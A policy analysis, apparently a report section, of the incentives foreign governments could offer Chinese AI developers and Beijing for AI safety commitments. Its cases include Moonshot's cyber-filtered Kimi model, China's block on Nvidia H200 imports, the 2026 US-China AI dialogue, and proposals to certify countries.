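Moonshot, which hadn't signed the Seoul commitments, went further than Zhipu in one respect. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the material and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills. The company announced the model on October 24, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by November 4.

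K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the restrictions. The failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, although the restricted model still did better than its predecessor. Someone who downloads the model can avoid a filter on the company's servers, but the model will still lack the missing knowledge. An attacker could restore some of it through further training, but that takes data, skill and computing power.

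Moonshot also stated something like a threshold, saying it aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is more of a rule than Zhipu's model card offers, but the limit rises whenever another developer releases a more dangerous model. If "absolute" includes closed models, Moonshot could publish weights that match the best hacking systems in the world and still meet that aim.

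The announcement came eight days after the draft export controls, which proposed a ban on exporting malware technology. Moonshot could hardly have filtered its data and trained a model of this size in eight days, so it must have decided earlier. It may have heard what officials were planning. If so, fear of a restriction would be one of its motives, and there would be even less need to explain the decision by a reward.

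In August, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a new top-level department at ByteDance that sits alongside the company's main AI and video businesses. In October, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a separate Alignment and Preparedness team. 吕 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门*, reports that the team's leader, Yan Lin, answers to the head of Seed. The team's work includes making agents safer and preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

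Some of the staff came from an existing responsible AI team, so the change is a little smaller than the new name suggests. But Seed also set out to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promised the team computing power comparable to that of the groups building its most advanced models. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) adds that Seed will seek independent testing. If the tests happen and ByteDance publishes the results, outsiders will learn much more from them than from the team's structure.

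Seed's stated reason was that safety and alignment will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. It may have meant that customers won't trust an unreliable agent, or that regulators might not allow one. Official interest was growing by then. In September, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

AsiaOne's reports mention no subsidy, faster approval or official praise before either company's measures. ByteDance already had plenty of official favor, including one of the first approvals for a public chatbot in 2023, but that came three years too early to be a reward for a safety team. Officials could still reward the companies later. If the CAC reviewed K3.1 Pro unusually quickly, for example, other developers might notice and copy Moonshot.

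### How far a firm can go alone

Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance all acted on things they control: when to publish weights, what data to train on, and whom to hire. None appears to have needed a reward from Beijing, and the authorities didn't visibly object. Foreign governments and customers can therefore ask companies for measures like these without first reaching an agreement with the Chinese state.

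Foreign governments should probably ask for something more specific than a signature. The Seoul organizers got signatures from one Chinese company in 2024 and two more soon afterward, but had received no safety framework from any of them by the time AI Frontiers checked. Moonshot, which isn't one of the three, later gave up some performance to make its model less dangerous. A customer could ask any of these developers to publish its misuse test results along with the weights, and choose another model if the developer refused.

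Companies have less freedom to share information with foreigners. The officials who met Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance discussed treating any leak of proprietary AI technology as an offense under the national security law. If they adopt this, a company that wants a foreign institute to examine an unreleased model will need to be sure that nobody can call that access a leak, and a prudent manager would ask the authorities first. Beijing could then block some of the most useful safety cooperation without opposing safety.

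Companies could also lose control over when they release models. At a roundtable in May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or limit them to users in China. Zhipu could then still delay a model longer than officials required, but it could no longer decide by itself that a two-week delay was enough.

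## Nvidia's H200 chips: an offer to firms that Beijing held back

Chinese companies need permission from both Washington and Beijing to buy advanced American chips, whereas Zhipu apparently needed nobody's permission to hold back its model's weights for two weeks. In 2026, the US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models. The companies badly wanted the chips, but Beijing kept most of the chips out.

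The H200 case shows what can happen when foreigners offer Chinese AI companies something valuable that Beijing would rather they didn't have, although the offer had nothing to do with AI safety.

### From approval to halt

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington eased its licensing policy in January to allow case-by-case review of applications, subject to security conditions. The chips are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China, so Washington can charge a 25 percent tariff on them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes this as a 25 percent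 cut of every sale for the US Treasury.

By May 2026, when Trump and Xi held a summit, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy H200s, but none had received any. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

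Beijing had started to relent by then. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relayed a report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s. On August 18, the Financial Times reported the first sizable deliveries, citing two people with knowledge of them. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips in the preceding weeks, and a few other companies expected similar shipments. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) added that Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each.

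The large shipments never followed. In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace".

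| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Washington's ceiling, if all ten companies could buy 100,000 | 1 million |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Beijing's expected total approvals, as reported in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | About 10,000 each |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Those sales can't include most of the Hong Kong stockpile, so Nvidia probably still owned most of those chips. Chinese companies have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card for over $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 each. If an H200 costs at least that much, $2.4 billion would buy no more than about 205,000.

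### How Beijing kept the chips out

Beijing's main tool was purchase approval. Tom's Hardware reports that H200 purchases need case-by-case approval from the NDRC. In August, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could order H200 products again, but 信報財經新聞's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* notes that the NDRC still had to approve each purchase.

According to the summary published with The Straits Times' report, officials also told companies directly that they had to state how many chips they wanted and why. Officials were willing to allow H200s for training models, but wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference (running trained models).

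Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border. But the city has too few data centers and too little spare power to run the chips in large numbers, so a company could take delivery there and still be unable to use them.

None of these reports cites a published ban, so officials can let in 10,000 chips one month and none the next without changing a rule. Despite the barrier, small quantities have entered the mainland through intermediaries. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier.

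The NDRC can also block a foreign company's purchase of a Chinese AI developer, as the Manus case showed.

Permission to import scarce chips is also a valuable regulatory favor. ByteDance's cloud subsidiary and Tencent, the first companies known to receive sizable deliveries, had both signed the AIIA's 2024 safety pledge, as had Alibaba and DeepSeek. But these companies are also among China's most important AI developers. The reported application covers the quantity and purpose of the chips, and nothing suggests that the NDRC considered how carefully companies test their models.

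### Why Beijing refused

Neither the NDRC nor MIIT answered Reuters' questions about the chips, so the explanations come from unnamed sources and outside analysts.

Industrial policy is the best-supported reason Beijing held the chips back. The Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted them kept outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow. Officials' treatment of training and inference fits that aim. They made an exception for training, where the H200 is especially useful because it has capabilities that Chinese alternatives don't yet match, and protected the market for inference, where Chinese chips could compete. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while staying focused on self-sufficiency.

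Reuters attributes the restrictions to concern about depending on American technology. Recent US policy gives Beijing good reason for that concern. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration stopped exports of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. A company that builds its data centers around American chips might be unable to expand them if the policy changes again. The Straits Times' summary also mentions cybersecurity concerns but gives no details.

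There is less evidence that Beijing was trying to strengthen its bargaining position. Hsiao (2026), in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, connects the July decision to the changing balance between American export leverage and China's drive for self-reliance. A government that can leave 600,000 chips in a warehouse looks less desperate for them, and so has less need to make concessions to get more. But no Chinese official is known to have given this as a reason, and Beijing could have done the same only to protect its chipmakers.

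### What a veto does to an inducement

The Chinese government stopped most sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies. The American government had issued licenses, Nvidia had chips it was willing to sell, and the companies wanted them, needed them and had the money to buy them.

The first section's inequality can take this into account. Let q be the share of a foreign benefit that a firm expects its government to let through. Accepting the offer pays only if

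V × (p1 − p0) × q > c

The American license let ByteDance buy up to 100,000 chips, but the company had only about 10,000 by August, so its q was at most about 0.1 at that time. A foreign government that based its offer on the full 100,000 would have overestimated the offer's appeal about tenfold.

A more generous offer may not solve the problem. If Beijing objects because the chips would take business from Chinese suppliers, doubling the number of chips gives it more reason to object, so q may fall as V rises.

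### Benefits that are harder to block

Chips are unusually easy for a government to block. Officials can find the few well-known buyers behind a large order, the shipments that have to cross a border, and the buildings full of power and cooling equipment that the chips need to run.

Beijing can block information less easily than chips. A Chinese engineer can download a published test for dangerous capabilities without an import permit, just as Shanghai AI Lab used testing software from the British government's AI safety institute. Research contacts are between the two. Beijing can keep a researcher from traveling, as it reportedly did with some DeepSeek employees, but it would find it harder to stop every video call about testing methods.

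Benefits that spread freely make poor rewards, because developers get them whether or not they make a safety commitment. Publishing a testing tool may still be an excellent idea, since it makes a commitment easier to keep.

Private technical help might be hard for Beijing to block and easy to withhold from companies that don't commit. For example, a foreign security institute could warn committed developers early about new jailbreaks and lend them an engineer for several days to help fix the problems. Beijing might object if the engineer asked to see an unreleased model, since officials have discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense. It would have less reason to object if the engineer only gave advice and took no information out of China. Developers are much more likely to receive this kind of help than 10,000 chips, though it is worth far less.

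The H200 case also can't show how Beijing would respond to an offer tied to safety. Reports on the American licenses mention security conditions, but no conditions on how a buyer tests or releases its models. Beijing's reasons for holding back the chips would have applied with or without a safety condition.

### If the licenses had required a safety framework

If Washington had added such a condition in January 2026, a developer that wanted H200s would have had to publish a safety framework with danger thresholds for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It could then have bought up to 100,000 chips in ten batches. Before each batch, an outside tester would have checked whether the developer had followed its own rules. The batches matter because Washington can't easily take back a chip once it is running in a Chinese data center.

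**The firm** would probably find the savings attractive. If a licensed eight-chip server cost 2 million yuan, a third of the unofficial price, a developer that would otherwise buy unofficially would save 4 million yuan per server. The first batch of 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers, for a total saving of 5 billion yuan. This estimate is generous, because few companies would buy so many chips at unofficial prices and some could make do with weaker ones. But if the framework and tests cost 100 million yuan, even a 5 percent chance of getting the first batch past Beijing would be worth more than that, at 250 million yuan on this estimate.

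The political risk could easily outweigh this gain. Suppose a leading developer's official standing is worth 10 billion yuan, the figure used in the DeepSeek section. If accepting an American condition raised the chance of losing that standing by 2 percentage points, the expected cost would be 200 million yuan. Adding 100 million for the tests would bring the total to 300 million, for a chance worth 250 million. The developer would therefore want to know what officials thought before it applied.

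A developer could also set a threshold so high that no model would cross it, or one that moves, like Moonshot's promise about the frontier of cyber capability. Washington would then have to judge whether the framework was good enough, and the developer would have to accept an American official's opinion on when its model was too dangerous to release.

Beijing would have to let the chips in and allow an American license to influence how Chinese companies release their models. If the safety framework looked Chinese, Beijing might find the safety requirement easier to accept than the chips, though it would be no keener on the chips themselves. A developer could base its thresholds on TC260's guidance, which already covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Shanghai AI Lab could run the tests and send Washington only the results.

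The NDRC would be the natural agency to approach, because it decides on the purchases and is reportedly also in charge of CnAISDA. It could in principle approve H200s only for developers with a framework, which would turn a foreign inducement into a Chinese one. It could also tell companies not to apply. That might leave things worse than before, because officials could come to see published thresholds as an American demand, and developers that had been considering publishing a framework voluntarily might decide not to.

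Washington would have to accept that its reward makes Chinese models more capable. More computing power can help a developer train a model better at hacking, so the safeguards would have to improve faster than the danger. An official who wants to keep America's lead might reject the exchange even if the safety work were excellent.

Congress would be another obstacle. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that many lawmakers consider the current controls too weak, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for advanced chip sales to China. A safety condition would strengthen the case for the sales, but probably not enough to satisfy people who don't want China to have the chips at all.

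The US government would also have to refuse a developer that broke its rules, and give up the revenue. At a rate of 25 percent, a quarter with $2.4 billion in sales would bring the government about $600 million. Harder still, the government would have to keep supplying a developer that followed its rules, even during a trade dispute. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China. A developer that had published a framework in the spring to get H200s would have seen the shipments stop in November without explanation, and would have little reason to trust a second offer.

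Washington could attach the condition to computing power abroad, which doesn't require chips to cross the Chinese border. Many Chinese companies rent American chips in data centers in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, exporters have needed a license for chips going to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

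The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions, and doesn't mention their safety practices. But American officials could use the rule's licenses to favor data centers whose Chinese customers publish frameworks and pass outside tests. They could also cut off a customer's access if it broke its promises, which they can't do once a chip is in Shanghai. Beijing could still order companies not to use these data centers, but it was willing to let them keep H200s outside the mainland, so it might object less to remote access than to imports.

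## Offers made to Beijing itself: the AI dialogue and US restriction lists

Since Beijing can stop Chinese companies from getting the Nvidia H200 chips they want, a foreign government might do better to make its offer to Beijing first. Washington had three chances to do this in 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks, warn each other about serious AI incidents, and keep humans involved in major military decisions. Nothing they announced requires a Chinese AI company to make or keep a safety commitment, and neither government is known to have offered the other anything in return for such a commitment.

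### What the two governments agreed

| Summit | Washington's account | Beijing's account | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A government-to-government dialogue on AI | Topics, participants and format |
| Washington, September 23–25 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | A dialogue and an incident mechanism | Which incidents count, and who answers |
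| Shenzhen, November 19 | Human involvement in major military decisions | AI "always under human control" | What each side must do, and who checks |

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced the dialogue on May 19. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted at the time that the White House had made no formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices.

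Bessent also expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks started after about 18 weeks. On September 20, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York, according to China Daily's *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York* (2026). They discussed AI during the trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

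The September summit produced the first written terms. In a fact sheet, the White House said that the dialogue would next meet by November and that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel. China's one-page statement covered the same two items but gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

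These gaps could make the channel much less useful. If a Chinese developer found that an unreleased model could break into banks, officials might not count this as an incident, because the model had harmed nobody. But a warning at that stage would be the most valuable kind, since banks abroad would still have time to prepare.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent raised a subject closer to company commitments, saying he expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met nine days later and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Describing the results on television, Bessent emphasized the agreement on military decisions. AsiaOne's account of the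 interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention any exchange of testing methods.

The military agreement is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. The White House announced the 2024 agreement in writing, whereas Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the new one. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes China's account as calling for AI to stay "always under human control", the phrase Xi had used in Shanghai in July. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

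### Who could carry out an agreement

Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States because Trump had already put him in charge of the trade negotiations it grew out of. The Treasury has little experience with AI, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched.

Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York. He oversees trade talks with Washington and has influence inside the NDRC, which approves chip purchases. During the summer, it was rumored that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, whose party commission sits above the CAC. The choice would matter to anyone hoping to reach AI companies, because Cai would be closer to the officials who decide whether a model may launch, while a trade negotiator can bargain over tariffs and restriction lists.

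Paul Triolo has argued that overlapping agencies and mandates will make the dialogue difficult. Asia Society develops this argument, describing an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know how to test advanced models usually can't make anyone act on the results, while those with that power can't run the tests. China's foreign and commerce ministries, for example, can negotiate but have no authority over its security and economic planning agencies.

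For example, the two presidents might promise to test whether each advanced model could help someone make biological weapons. In China, Shanghai AI Lab could write the test, but TC260 would have to turn it into a standard and the CAC would have to make companies use it. The Ministry of State Security might then object to showing Americans the results. Each body could delay the work without opposing the agreement.

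The American side would have similar trouble. CAISI has the most experience with testing, but developers work with it voluntarily and it can't stop a release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new director in April after four days. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, although it was publishing them again by September. China could reasonably ask whether an American promise to test models would still hold after the official who made it had left.

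The only earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, is the usual example of a mismatch. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He is well informed, but he was part of the government he is praising. Asia Society says the American side also relied on generalists. The foreign ministry led for China, but Geopolitechs notes that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT took part too, so the agencies that regulate Chinese AI companies were represented in Geneva but weren't in charge.

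### What Chinese contacts wanted

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin asked Chinese contacts what they wanted from the United States. Graylin and colleagues rank the answers by how often and how strongly people raised them. The answers suggest what Beijing might value, though they are not official demands.

The most common request was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its restriction lists. The best known of these lists is the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need a license to sell covered technology to a company on it, and officials often deny the license. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against designations they consider unjustified. Huawei, however, has accepted that its status is permanent and was not part of the request.

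The second request was for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Chinese contacts considered this more achievable than access to EUV machines, the equipment needed to make such chips in China. That seems right, because Washington could stop TSMC's deliveries if relations soured but could not easily take back a machine.

Third, the contacts were willing to invest jointly with Americans, both in the United States and in AI infrastructure in developing countries. They also suggested that Beijing could press its companies to compete less aggressively abroad.

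Although companies would receive most of these benefits, only governments can agree to them. Alibaba can hire lobbyists, but it can't trade a Chinese policy for its removal from a US restriction list. Beijing can, but it would presumably want something for the whole country, or at least for several companies. A careful developer might then find that Beijing had used the available goodwill to help a more important competitor.

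The lists also show that safety promises have counted for little in Washington. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. The department's stated concern was China's military modernization, which a safety framework does not address. Zhipu's competitors could see that its promise to foreign governments had not protected it from US restrictions.

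The United States has traded a delisting for China's cooperation on another subject before. In November 2023, the Commerce Department removed a forensic institute of China's police ministry from the Entity List to get Beijing's help against fentanyl, and two months later the two countries launched a working group on drugs. Removing a large AI company would be much harder, but the case shows that Beijing will accept a delisting in exchange for cooperation.

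### What Washington should offer

McGuire would offer Beijing talks but no technology. He thinks the two countries share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons. But he argues that China mainly fears falling further behind, sees safety talks as a way to get technology, and would not accept limits that stopped it from catching up. Even if China accepted such limits, he says, nobody could verify its compliance. He also points out that China has a poor record on arms control and never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow quickly agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

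McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's position: give it the technology it wants, wait for an AI disaster, or put it under "maximum pressure". He prefers pressure. Before the May summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and that tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would expect Washington to catch them if they cheated.

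Events since May support part of this argument. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still agreed to guardrails, so pressure doesn't necessarily end talks. But there is no sign yet that pressure produces concessions. McGuire also predicted that the two countries would accept human control only over nuclear weapons, since neither would give up AI's advantages elsewhere in the military. The Shenzhen agreement goes further, at least in words.

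The H200 case creates a different problem for McGuire. Beijing is keeping out chips its companies are allowed to buy, so it is evidently willing to accept slower progress for independence. More pressure could convince Chinese leaders that they were right to build their own supply chain, without making them any keener on an agreement. McGuire could reply that Beijing is still under pressure, because it let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest.

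In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings at which US and Chinese government experts would share methods for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons misuse, and AI failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The meetings would involve no bargaining, and neither side would have to do anything in return for what it learned. MacCarthy and Schonander think trust is too low for red lines or limits on releases, and that export controls belong in separate negotiations.

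They also warn Washington not to use the talks to push China away from open-weight models. Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the US government itself encourages open models. But the subject will be hard to avoid, because Bessent's original aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and anyone can download the models that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot publish. The experts could start with ways to make safeguards harder to remove, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as an unsolved technical problem.

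The proposed common test has a good chance of surviving because it requires so little. According to an insider's account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Chinese officials were reluctant to talk with the Biden administration at first, partly because of export controls, but agreed when they saw that the world expected leadership and that talking had little downside for them. However, because the test would be shared freely, it wouldn't reward a company for making a safety commitment, so a developer that has refused to publish danger thresholds would have no new reason to publish them.

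Graylin proposes a small trade. Washington would take a few non-sensitive companies off its lists in a conditional pilot, and the two countries would adopt a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both recognize. He accepts much of the skeptics' case: delisting gives away real capability, Beijing gives up little in its offers, and its idea of safety still centers on controlling information. But he would judge a deal by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check what the other is doing. Washington could reverse a delisting if the company or Beijing broke the terms.

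Of these proposals, only Graylin's could reward a company directly for its conduct. Beijing is also much less likely to veto this offer than the chip licenses. It held back the H200s because they threatened its chipmakers, but its own contacts are asking for delisting.

Keeping the reward tied to safety is difficult. Suppose delisting would be worth 500 million yuan to a cloud company, and that publishing a safety framework and paying for outside tests would cost 100 million. If the commitment raises the company's chance of delisting from 10 percent to 50 percent, it is worth 200 million yuan, and the company should make it. But suppose trade negotiators are also discussing the lists, and the company thinks it has a 40 percent chance of being delisted even without the commitment. The commitment then adds only 10 percentage points, worth 50 million yuan, which is less than it costs, so the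 company should wait for the trade deal.

This is a serious risk when the same officials handle trade and AI. To avoid it, Washington would have to name the companies in the pilot and rule out delisting them for any other reason, which Bessent might not want to do before a tariff negotiation.

The pilot would also face the bureaucratic problem that Triolo describes. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a committee of several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A single department could therefore block the pilot unless the president intervened. Graylin and colleagues acknowledge that the United States lacks the officials to run such an arrangement and the political support to sustain it.

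### Certifying countries instead of companies

A more ambitious proposal would make access to foreign markets and technology depend on how well a government regulates its AI companies. Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. It would work in four steps:

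1. Member countries agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each country writes these standards into its own rules and enforces them on its companies.
3. The organization checks whether the country's rules and enforcement are good enough, and certifies it if they are.
4. Members refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to them.

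The trade rules could be a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certification. Trager and colleagues borrow from existing organizations, such as the international aviation body that audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Other governments can restrict flights from countries that fall short.

Certifying countries has a practical advantage for China. Foreign inspectors would examine whether Chinese regulators had suitable tests, used them, and stopped companies that failed, so they wouldn't need to enter DeepSeek's offices or see its unreleased models. Beijing would keep control of its companies' secrets, and companies wouldn't have to choose between the demands of a foreign government and those of their own.

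The effect on companies depends on enforcement within China. Suppose ten Chinese developers each sell 2 billion yuan of AI services a year to member countries. One of them could save 50 million yuan by skipping its safety tests, which would raise China's risk of losing certification for a year by 1 percentage point. The expected cost to all ten companies is 1 percent of 20 billion yuan, or 200 million. But the company that skips the tests bears only a tenth of that, 20 million, so it still expects to gain 30 million.

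Chinese regulators would consider the whole 200 million. They could make the careless company comply by refusing to let it launch, a power the CAC already has. The foreign trade benefit from certification would therefore give Chinese officials a reason to enforce safety rules, the incentive missing from the cases so far.

If China had no certificate, a developer that tested its models thoroughly would face the same import ban as one that didn't. A company's safety commitment wouldn't change its chance of avoiding the ban unless the company could persuade the Chinese government to improve its rules.

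Neither China nor the United States would qualify under a strict standard today. China might find it easier to qualify than many people would expect, because the CAC already enforces its filing rules, but China has no required test for frontier risk. The United States has skilled testers, but its June 2026 executive order leaves participation in testing voluntary.

The politics would be harder. AI Safety in China quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants reciprocal exchanges on model testing but says China wouldn't accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, so Beijing would have to help write the standards. China also has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded in Shanghai in July. But several of Graylin's contacts volunteered support for an international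 standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. Their support is a reason to ask about trade penalties, though it is not a promise to accept them.

An import ban would also be harder to enforce on open-weight models than on robots, because programmers can download the models in minutes without going through customs. Members could forbid their companies to use models from uncertified countries, though criminals would ignore the rule.

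### Beijing or the companies

The best argument for approaching Beijing is that it can bind every Chinese developer at once. If Zhipu alone agrees to delay dangerous models, a competitor can release one the next day. A CAC rule would apply to both, so neither would lose customers to the other by being careful. Beijing can also block almost any valuable offer to a company, and its approval would remove the political risk that might make a manager refuse the offer.

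But getting anything from Beijing takes a long time. In the 18 weeks between the May summit and the first talks, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, held back its weights and then released them. Companies make such decisions in days or weeks, and a foreign institute that wants to suggest a better test has to reach them before the release.

Companies also know more than governments, because their engineers can see how a model behaves during training, which safeguards fail, and how much a restriction would cost. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, says in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that both governments are still recruiting experts and forming positions, while much of the knowledge they need is in companies, universities and safety organizations. Some company leaders are also willing to discuss AI safety in public. Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, notes that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and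 Zhipu's Tang Jie have recently talked about safety evaluation.

Diplomatic crises are another reason not to rely on Beijing alone. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident the next year, the US defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call. The new AI channel could fail the same way, since the most dangerous incidents are likely to happen when relations are already bad.

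Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for the dialogue. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is too small and too dependent on one diplomat's network to be conclusive, but the more pessimistic group was the one with experience of official talks.

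Such crises are less likely to disrupt contacts with companies, though Beijing's limits on travel and technology sharing could still interrupt them. US restriction lists are also an obstacle. A lawyer at an American lab might advise against any technical exchange with Zhipu, even about safety, because it might break export rules.

Whether to make an offer to a company or to Beijing therefore depends on the request. A company can take steps like Zhipu's and Moonshot's without waiting for a summit. Beijing has to be involved when it can block the reward, or when a careful company would lose too much to its competitors.

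Outsiders could also make the smaller request that Beijing not interfere with safety work. Officials could publish a short list of things that companies may share with foreign institutes, such as test questions, summaries of results and descriptions of new jailbreaks. This would be easy for Beijing and require no new agency. A manager who fears being accused of leaking secrets might value the list more than a subsidy.

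### Working through the technical bodies

CAICT, CnAISDA and TC260 offer a third route, between the top of the government and the companies. They know the subject better than trade negotiators and have more official influence than any developer. Triolo sees them as parts of a growing network in which different organizations test models, study risks and write standards.

CnAISDA would be the easiest to approach, but it doesn't test models itself and has no power over companies. Asia Society warns that pairing this network with CAISI, a government agency, could be awkward. CAICT has closer ties to developers through its pledges, and TC260 has the most direct path to binding rules through the filing procedure.

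A foreign institute could begin with one narrow test, such as whether a model helps a beginner plan a biological attack. It would work on the method with Shanghai AI Lab, and both would run the test on the same open-weight models to see whether their results agreed. CAICT could then invite the companies that signed its pledge to try the test and report any problems. If the test worked, TC260's safety group, which the Lab's director chairs, could propose it as a standard. The CAC would still have to adopt it, but by then Chinese experts would have helped design it and Chinese companies would have used it.

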